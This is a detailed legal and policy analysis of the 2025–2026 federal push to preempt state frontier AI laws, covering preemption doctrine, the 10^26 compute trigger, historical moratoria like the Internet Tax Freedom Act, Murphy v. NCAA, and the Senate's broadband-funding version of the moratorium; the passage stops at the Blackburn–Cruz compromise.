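# The federal drive to override state frontier AI laws, 2025–2026, and how exposed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are

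## How federal law overrides state law, and what a compute trigger does

Between May 2025 and December 2026, the United States Congress and the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through a ten-year ban, conditions on federal grants, an executive order, litigation and new bills. Two of the state laws at risk concern the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both mainly require companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That threshold determines which models the laws cover, and how far the federal government can override them depends on long-established constitutional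 doctrine.

### Preemption and its three forms

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's law conflicts. When federal law displaces state law in this way, lawyers call it preemption. Preemption is common. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists drugs, banking, air transport, car safety and tobacco among the industries whose rules it shapes. In each dispute, courts try to determine what Congress intended, starting with the words of the statute.

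Congress sometimes says outright that a federal law overrides state law, which is called express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Such a law overrides only the state laws its wording covers. Under the 1978 act, states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences, as Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism*.

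Field preemption occurs when Congress, without saying so, regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room. Pennsylvania once required foreigners to register with the state, pay a fee and carry an identity card. Congress already had a complete registration scheme, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that the state's version was preempted. Courts are wary of field preemption because it is the most drastic form, displacing even state laws that agree with federal law. A long and intricate federal statute does not prove that Congress meant to take over a field, and judges tend to define the field narrowly. Nuclear safety is a federal field, yet in 1983 the Court let California delay new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because the state's concern was economic. California could hardly defend SB 53 on economic grounds, since it is a safety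 law on its face.

Conflict preemption requires only that a state rule conflict with a federal one. The clearest case is when obeying both is impossible. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both, and the state rule would be preempted. Courts also apply a looser test, setting aside state laws that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued under state law that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints so that costs would fall and drivers would get used to airbags. The Court held that the claim was preempted because it would defeat that plan. In 2011 it allowed a similar claim about a rear seatbelt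 because regulators had given carmakers that choice only for minor reasons of design and cost.

Courts have at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace laws made under a state's traditional power to protect health and safety, unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". A law about catastrophic risks from AI seems a natural candidate for this presumption, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied it erratically. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it where the statute contains an express preemption clause. A clearly drafted preemption clause in a federal statute is therefore the surest way to override SB 53.

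### Floors, ceilings and bare moratoria

How much state law a federal rule displaces depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal pesticide statute contains both. A state may restrict the sale or use of a pesticide more tightly than federal law does, as long as it permits nothing that federal law prohibits. But a state may not impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

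The same choice would determine how much of a state AI law survives. Suppose Congress required only that every developer of a very large model publish a safety plan. If that rule were a floor, California could still require incident reports as well. If it were a ceiling over the whole subject of AI safety, California could no longer require those reports, though developers would still have to publish a plan.

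A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing a kind of law for a set period. Congress can pass one without putting any federal rule in its place, in which case AI developers might owe no comparable duties. The House of Representatives passed such a moratorium in May 2025. Bullock writes that it would have eliminated nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". He grants that neither a broad ban nor one without federal rules behind it was new, but a ban that was both had no precedent. States are broadly barred from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones, but the Food and Drug Administration runs an elaborate regulatory system of its own. Congress replaced airline regulation with competition in 1978, but that was a narrow subject it had decades of experience with. Bullock does concede a reason for acting early, since rules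 written while a technology is young can lock an industry into bad habits that later legislators find hard to undo.

### What a president can do alone

A president cannot preempt state law by executive order. An executive order announces policy and instructs the president's own officials. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, stresses that President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 neither preempted any state AI law nor purported to. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules and that Congress has not delegated that power.

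Delegation matters because federal agencies can preempt state law. In *Geier*, the rule that defeated the plaintiffs came from the Department of Transportation, acting under a statute that told it to set car safety standards. No comparable statute exists for AI. Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but the commission draws its powers from the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services. Bullock reports that specialists almost unanimously agree that the act gives the commission no authority over AI. The Biden administration faced a similar lack of authority when it tried to regulate AI. Its Commerce Department had to rely on the Defense Production Act when it tried to make developers report on their largest models, and even that was controversial.

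An order can still cause trouble for a state by directing federal officials to sue, withhold grants and draft bills. Even without a federal statute, officials can ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, though the judge has to agree. These challenges usually rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce.

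### Counting to 10^26

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it processes text in fragments called tokens, each a word or part of one, and software repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustment takes about four more. That gives the standard estimate:

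training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens of text (1.7 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in the two state laws. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a pause, would need nearly four months to do this. A model a tenth of the size, trained on the same text, would take about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act for models that may pose "systemic risk".

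The estimate is rough. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and in those models only the parameters used count in the formula. The calculation here also covers only the first stage of training, on text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves through scored attempts at tasks. Developers now use a good deal of compute for that stage.

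### Why legislators chose compute

A compute trigger is a legal rule that applies once a model's training compute passes a set number. Its main advantage is that a company can estimate the total before it spends the money, and well before anyone can test the finished model, because it has to settle the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. Nobody has to argue about whether a model is "dangerous" to know if the law applies. Small developers also don't need a special exemption, because a start-up or a university laboratory cannot pay for 10^26 operations.

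The case for treating training compute as a sign of danger rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute perform better. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) presents compute triggers as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models for closer attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", less directly tied to harm than tests of a model's abilities but much easier to measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler conclude that a trigger should decide which models regulators look at, through notification and testing, and that the results should then decide what precautions a model needs. They also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

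### SB 1047 and the veto

The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in American policy in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to determine when developers had to report to the federal government. California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to keep the ability to switch off models under their control and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom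 Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports that many in the industry, including OpenAI, strongly opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly objecting to its trigger. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, and so held a large model doing something trivial to the same stringent standards as one making critical decisions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reports that no known model had crossed 10^26 even by early 2025, so the bill would not have covered any known model when Newsom vetoed it.

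Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it rested on evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but imposes a much lighter burden. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law designed largely to produce evidence, under which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so compute alone no longer determines which duties a developer has.

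As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can reach any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, warns that regulators must either raise the threshold over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. But training methods are also improving, so a developer can build a strong model with less compute and stay below the threshold.

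The second effect has turned out to be large. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The figure, given in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a trigger of 10^26 alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. This partly supports Newsom's view, although the models below the threshold were general-purpose products of one of the richest laboratories in the world, not the small specialised systems he had in mind.

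Anthropic's remedy is a lower threshold. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A few days before the disclosure, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had objected that a 10^25 cutoff would raise costs for smaller developers and favor better-funded ones. He put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times that cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is stronger against a compute trigger alone than against one paired with a revenue test like California's, which spares smaller companies the heavier duties, although a smaller company that crossed the compute threshold would still have to report serious incidents.

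## Earlier federal bans on state technology rules, from 1998

The idea of a federal pause on state AI laws came from how Congress treated taxes on the early internet. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested it in a 2024 paper that drew on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Thierer presented the idea to a House working group that April, a month before a moratorium appeared in a bill.

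### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

As more people went online in the mid-1990s, some states and cities began to tax internet access. Ideas at the time ranged as far as "bit taxes", charged in proportion to internet use, White (2007) told the Senate in *Internet Access Tax Moratorium*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The sponsors of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Chris Cox, counted more than 30,000 jurisdictions that could try to tax online commerce, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998).

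President Clinton signed the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* on 21 October 1998. For three years it barred states and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, which in practice meant sales tax on a customer's monthly bill. It also barred "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax was multiple if two states taxed the same sale and neither gave credit for tax paid to the other. It was discriminatory if, say, a state charged a higher rate on a book bought online than on the same book bought in a shop. Ordinary sales taxes on goods bought online could continue.

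States that already taxed internet access could also keep doing so if they had generally imposed and actually enforced the tax before October 1998. Thirteen states qualified. Congress intended the three-year ban to allow time to think, and the act created an Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce to study the question and report back.

Congress then extended the ban eight times (Congressional Research Service, *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 2016). The first extension expired on 1 November 2003 and the ban lapsed (Nellen, *Internet Tax Moratorium Update*, 2004). Congress revived it retroactively in 2004, renewed it in 2007 for another seven years, and passed five short extensions in 2014 and 2015, mostly in spending bills. One of these lasted only 11 days. The Senate Commerce Committee had recommended a permanent ban as early as 2003, but Congress didn't pass one until February 2016,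 as part of a trade bill that cleared the Senate by 75 votes to 20 (Journal of Accountancy, *Congress enacts permanent ban on state and local internet taxes*, 2016). The states that still taxed internet access had until 30 June 2020 to stop.

Even this narrow ban caused years of argument over its scope. Some states taxed DSL, a broadband service that runs over telephone lines, because they considered it telecommunications rather than internet access, while cable broadband went untaxed. The 2004 extension brought DSL under the ban and let states tax telephone calls made over the internet. GAO and the telecommunications industry still disagreed about whether the ban covered the network capacity that internet providers buy to serve their customers. White testified that officials in some states had planned to stop taxing this capacity, although GAO considered the taxes lawful. These disputes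 concerned one kind of tax on one service, and "artificial intelligence" is much harder to define than "internet access".

### What the tax ban cost and what it achieved

Nobody knows how much revenue the states gave up, because it depends on which of them would have taxed internet access without the federal ban. The highest estimate the Congressional Research Service cites, $6.5 billion a year, comes from *Congress Should End*, a 2014 Center on Budget and Policy Priorities paper that opposed extending the ban. The estimate assumes that every state and locality would have applied its sales tax to internet access, which the Congressional Research Service thought unlikely. Several states exempt from the ban had dropped their taxes voluntarily, and California had adopted its own moratorium in 1999. The seven states that still taxed access in 2016, including Texas and Ohio, collected about $563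 million a year in total.

Ending the exemption was expected to cost less by comparison. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2003 that states and localities would lose between $160 million and a little over $200 million a year by 2008. White estimated the loss at about 0.1% of tax revenue for the states exempt since 1998.

There is little evidence that the ban brought people online. The Congressional Research Service reasoned that a lower price should attract more users and that each new user makes the network more valuable to existing users. But the ban also lowered the price for the many households that would have subscribed even with the tax, so part of the subsidy was wasted. Price was also a minor obstacle, since only about 6% of people who stayed offline gave cost as their reason in a 2013 survey. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argued in 2007 that a bill 5 or 10%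 lower would do little for households that had no computer or no interest in the internet. Internet use did grow quickly after 1998, but it is hard to attribute much of that growth to the tax ban.

### Spam, spaceflight and food labels

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is a closer precedent for the AI industry, which fears strict state laws and hopes for a weaker federal rule to replace them. By 2003 most states had some law on unsolicited commercial email, and California had just passed one of the strictest. It required advertisers to get a recipient's consent before sending anything and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, the same day that CAN-SPAM did. The federal act lets companies send commercial email without asking first, as long as they identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and stop when the recipient opts out. It displaces state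 laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception". State laws not specific to email, such as those on fraud and trespass, survived.

In effect, the act barred states from going further than federal law except against deception, and that exception proved narrower than some states had hoped. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that Oklahoma could not penalise trivial inaccuracies in an email's headers, because Congress had meant to exempt only laws against real deceit.

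The "learning period" for commercial human spaceflight restricts federal rather than state regulation. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 told the Department of Transportation not to regulate the design or operation of spacecraft to protect the people on board, unless a serious injury or a dangerous incident had exposed a problem. Passengers had to receive a written account of the risks and consent to them. The department kept its power to protect people on the ground. The pause was due to end in 2012, but Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, and after several short extensions to the start of 2028. Congress voted for the extension to 2023 even though a test pilot had died a year earlier, in October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up.

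Spaceflight is a poor precedent for a ban on state laws because the pause restrained a federal agency rather than the states. The launch statute expressly lets states set stricter requirements that are consistent with it.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) adds the case of genetically modified food, in which Congress reacted to one state's law. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on such food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labeling rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. No other state had a labeling requirement in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute the speed of the response partly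 to this activity in other states and partly to experts' view that the food posed no additional risk.

| Measure | Breadth | Duration | Federal rule behind it | Existing state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | Taxes on internet access; multiple or discriminatory taxes on online sales | Three years, extended eight times, permanent since 2016 | None | Existing access taxes exempt until 2020 |
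| CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | State laws aimed at commercial email | Permanent | Yes, weaker than California's | Displaced, except for bans on deception |
| Spaceflight learning period, 2004 | Federal rules for the safety of people on board | Eight years, extended repeatedly, now to 2028 | Launch licences and informed consent | Unaffected |
| Food labeling law, 2016 | State labels for genetically modified food | Permanent | Yes, weaker than Vermont's | Displaced |
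| House AI moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all state laws aimed at AI | Ten years | None | Displaced, with some exceptions |

Of the four earlier measures, only the tax ban blocked state action without putting federal regulation in its place, which is why advocates of the AI moratorium relied on it so heavily. It was also the most lenient in one respect, because states that already had such taxes kept them for more than twenty years. An AI moratorium on the same pattern would have blocked new state laws and left existing ones in place.

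### What each side took from the precedents

In testimony to Congress, Thierer cited the tax ban and the spaceflight act as proof that Congress had used moratoria before to protect interstate commerce and promote innovation. He said a pause would give developers "breathing space" and help a national market to form. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, argued that AI is plainly interstate commerce and that no company can comply with fifty different sets of rules, so Congress should preempt state AI laws as it had preempted internet taxes.

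Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, answered that the tax ban had concerned transactions that crossed state lines, whereas much of what states do about AI is local. Her example was a Tennessee company that makes educational software for Tennessee schools. A tax is also easy to recognise, while the House text extended to any computation that produces a score and materially influences a human decision. Goodman thought it might cover a city's system for deciding which buildings to inspect first. Three years is plausibly long enough to learn something, but she called ten "virtually forever in AI time".

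Bullock cites the tax ban and airline deregulation as cases where removing narrow, well-understood state rules was wise because Congress had specifically decided that neither level of government should regulate the matter. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, similarly said that federal moratoria are rare and have usually covered specific technologies, such as commercial drones, that a federal agency already regulates. Bracy reported his comments for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

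The critics are right about breadth, but the precedents on duration should worry them more than Goodman's comparison suggests. The three-year tax ban became permanent, and the eight-year spaceflight pause will have lasted at least 23 years. A short term, like the three years in a 2026 House draft, therefore gives little assurance that California and New York would get their powers back.

Thierer's original proposal was also narrower than what the House passed. According to Goodman, it targeted new general-purpose AI regulators and bills like SB 1047, and would have let states impose transparency requirements. Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act might have survived Thierer's version, since both laws consist largely of such requirements. The House text, however, expressly covered state rules on "documentation".

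### Murphy v. NCAA

All of these precedents predate 2018, when a Supreme Court decision on sports betting changed how the Court describes preemption. A 1992 federal statute made it unlawful for states to "authorize" sports betting but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. In 2014, New Jersey repealed part of its own ban. The NCAA and the professional leagues sued and won in the lower courts, which held that repealing a ban amounted to authorizing the activity.

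In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those rulings and struck down the federal statute. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion relied on the anticommandeering rule, under which Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. The Court had applied the rule twice before. In 1992 it rejected a requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it, and in 1997 it rejected a requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

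The leagues argued that those two laws had required states to act, whereas the betting law only barred them from acting. Alito called this distinction "empty" and compared the betting law to installing federal officers in state legislatures to stop members from voting on bills Congress disliked. He also gave practical reasons for the rule. Voters can tell whom to blame when Congress regulates directly, and Congress has to weigh a program's cost when it can't make the states pay.

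Taken literally, this would endanger many ordinary federal statutes, because Congress often words a preemption clause as an order to states. The Airline Deregulation Act, for instance, said that no state "shall enact or enforce" the laws it covered. Alito answered that the wording does not matter. A valid preemption provision must exercise a power the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. The airline act qualified because it gave airlines a federal right to set fares and routes, subject only to federal constraints. The betting law gave nobody a right to take bets and placed no restriction on anyone who did, so it could only be an order to the states.

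### Would a bare AI moratorium pass?

The House moratorium said that no state "may enforce" laws regulating AI, and it set no federal rule for developers. *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025), a Just Security article by the law professor David Rubenstein, argues that this was "not a close case" because the text did not even purport to regulate private conduct. The airline act did something similar, but it operated within a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, and AI has none. Rubenstein accepts that Congress could satisfy the Court by creating an explicit right to engage in some activity. But the right has to be more than a by-product of blocking state laws, or the difference between preemption and commandeering disappears.

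Fu and Phillips-Robins go further and read *Murphy* as holding that Congress may not bar states from regulating a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. Even the Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* warned that the moratorium might face serious legal obstacles, though it welcomed the measure as a defence of free-market innovation.

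Riggs, then a law student at Yale, gives the fullest reply in *Moratoria After Murphy*. Riggs thinks that broad preemption with no federal standard would be bad policy but constitutional. *Murphy* allows preemption by a law that either restricts private actors or gives them rights, and Congress can create a right without building a regulatory scheme around it. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a system to regulate contracting. Courts also strike down state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause when Congress has passed nothing, as the Supreme Court did with an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps. Riggs argues that it would be odd if Congress could not displace state laws by statute when the Commerce Clause can displace them by itself.

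Riggs also considers a subtler objection. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then forbids new state AI laws, and Montana tries to pass the same ban. Students in Montana may now do something that students in California may not, so Congress does not seem to have given anyone a federal right to do it. Riggs replies that preemption clauses often apply to kinds of law rather than kinds of conduct. An airline is free of state laws about fares, for example, but can still be liable if it charges passengers of different races different prices. On this view, a moratorium gives companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws. The objection has less force against the House text, which barred the enforcement of both old and new laws.

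Riggs has the better argument on the wording of the opinion. The opinion refers to laws that confer rights as well as laws that impose restrictions, and it does not say that a right needs a regulatory scheme behind it. Describing a moratorium as a grant of rights also doesn't justify too much, as Rubenstein fears, because the same description would not have saved the betting law. That law made states keep their restrictions on private people, while an AI moratorium would release developers from duties they would otherwise have. Rubenstein can still point out that the opinion's main examples of valid preemption, such as airlines, generic drugs and the registration of foreigners, all come from fields that Congress had regulated in detail. The tax ban comes closest to being an exception, and Goodman notes that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate that too.

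*Murphy* therefore gives SB 53 and the RAISE Act limited protection. It might defeat a bare ban on state AI laws, though the ban would be more likely to survive if Congress worded it as an immunity from liability under those laws, as Riggs advises. Congress could still set a national transparency rule for frontier developers and give them a right to follow that rule alone, which would satisfy either reading of the case. Goodman's doubt about federal power over purely local AI helps the two states even less, because frontier developers sell the same models nationwide.

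## The ten-year moratorium and its 99–1 defeat, May to July 2025

House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the clause on Sunday 11 May 2025, two days before the committee met to consider it. Bracy reported that the clause would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years.

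House Republicans changed the clause twice before the floor vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. They narrowed it to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May.

### What the House text would have blocked

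As passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 1* placed the ban next to $500 million for the Commerce Department to replace its old computer systems with commercial AI. The two provisions were largely unrelated. The ban applied to every state, whether or not it received federal money.

The definitions were very broad. An AI model was any software component that uses AI and turns a defined set of inputs into outputs by "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part", which would include a car with AI-based braking as well as a chatbot. Goodman was worried about the category of automated decision systems because it included software that merely produces a score. The definitions did not depend on a model's size or abilities, so the clause treated a law about catastrophic risk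 the same way as a law about screening tenants.

The first exception let states keep enforcing laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up permits, zoning and procurement for it. Such a law could not impose any "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability" or other requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable technology the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. The text joined these conditions with "and", so read literally it excluded ordinary consumer protection statutes, which are not passed to promote AI. The later Senate text changed the key "and" to "or". A separate exception let states enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

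SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills at this point. The clause barred only enforcement, so California and New York could have passed them but not enforced them until mid-2035. A duty to publish a safety plan is a documentation requirement, and a duty to report serious incidents falls under "other requirement". Both duties apply only to AI developers, so the exception for general laws would not have covered them.

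A state might have found a few gaps in the moratorium. Both laws rely on civil fines, but if California had made a breach of SB 53 a minor crime, the exception for criminal penalties, read literally, would have applied. California could also have argued that SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers regulate employers rather than models. It might have tried to enforce rules on models that a company had trained but not released, arguing that they had not yet "entered into interstate commerce". That argument would probably have failed, because courts usually read interstate commerce broadly.

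### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. The budget reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass a bill on taxes and spending with a simple majority, which gives the party in power an incentive to add unrelated policies. To prevent this, the Byrd rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy. Any senator can object to such a provision, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule.

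Senators apply the Byrd rule even to very small provisions. On the day of the AI vote, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, used it to strike the three lines on the bill's first page that gave the bill its name (Congressional Record, 2025).

The House clause was an obvious target for a procedural challenge in the Senate because a bare ban on state laws costs the Treasury nothing. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wanted a single national rule because "AI doesn't understand state borders", but he told Fortune (2025) in May that he was unsure the ban could get through Senate procedure.

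Congress can, however, attach conditions to money it spends. In a memo written during the negotiations, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, explained that the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore had to turn the ban into a condition for receiving a grant.

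### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Cruz published his first attempt on 5 June, inserting the moratorium into the statute governing BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband grant programme for states. A state that broke the moratorium could get no new BEAD money. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) noted that the Commerce Department could also claw back money it had already committed.

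Cruz's version was still a ban with a penalty. *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* reproduces the text, which barred any "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Every state was an eligible entity, whether or not it took any new money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that the ban stood on its own and that the funding clauses only served to enforce it. Cruz had also dropped the House's exception for criminal laws.

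The parliamentarian raised concerns, and Cruz rewrote the clause. The new version, published on 25 June, called the moratorium a "temporary pause", a change that Axios (2025) linked to the Byrd rule. It added $500 million to BEAD, partly for AI infrastructure, and applied the pause to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law.

Cruz and his opponents then disagreed about which money was at stake. Cruz described a voluntary bargain in which a state would agree to pause its AI rules to get part of the new $500 million. His committee insisted that the pause applied "if-and only if" a state took the new money, Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* reported. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text still put all $42 billion at risk.

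The 25 June wording supported Cantwell's reading. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress pointed out that the condition applied to money available under "this section", and that section governed all of BEAD. Every state would have had to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause, even if it wanted none of the $500 million. The federal government had formally committed the original money but had not paid most of it out, so Commerce officials could have withheld approval of a state's final broadband plan until the state complied with the pause.

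The clause on withdrawing grants was just as broad. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that it covered "grant funds" without limiting them to the new appropriation. A state that accepted a few million dollars and then lost a dispute over one of its laws could forfeit its entire broadband grant. Even a state that refused the new money was not clearly safe, because if Commerce withdrew its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state could get the money back only by accepting the moratorium. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, complained that a single dollar of new BEAD money would bring a state under the moratorium.

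Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran BEAD, made Cruz's position harder to defend by writing online that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". An optional grant programme could do that only if every state joined it.

On 26 June the parliamentarian advised Cruz to rewrite the clause again. The next day he published a narrower text that tied the pause to the new $500 million, and News From The States reported that the parliamentarian allowed it. The Center for American Progress thought this resolved nearly all of its objections. But one large problem remained. Under the amendment Cruz later took to the Senate floor, a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause could still lose "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase not limited to the new money. Arnold and Bullock considered the issue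 unresolved as late as 30 June.

Both sides were therefore right, but about different drafts. The 25 June text plausibly put every state's BEAD grant at risk. From 27 June, a state could avoid that risk by refusing the new money, but if it accepted any, it risked all the money it had received from BEAD.

Bullock and Arnold also thought companies could probably enforce the pause themselves. The text flatly prohibited a covered state from enforcing its AI laws, and courts had let airlines sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. A developer that expected California to sue it could have asked a federal judge to rule first, or waited and used the pause as its defence. In their Byrd rule memo, they argued that this created a second procedural problem. A state can promise not to enforce a law in return for a grant, but a right for companies that are not parties to the grant is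 hard to describe as one of its conditions. They suggested making the loss of the new money the only penalty. The parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on the point.

The new structure mattered more to California and New York than any change to the definitions. Under the House text and Cruz's first version, neither state could have kept the power to enforce a frontier AI law, whatever it did. From 27 June, each could have kept it by turning down a share of the fund. The bill set aside $25 million of that fund to negotiate bulk purchasing deals. The remaining $475 million came to less than $10 million a state if divided evenly, which gave neither state much reason to give up its AI laws. If either had taken the money, it could not have enforced its frontier law, because the pause still covered documentation requirements.

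### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect recording artists and children. The pause would have suspended laws like her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which restricts the use of AI to imitate a performer's voice. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced an amendment that shortened the pause to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

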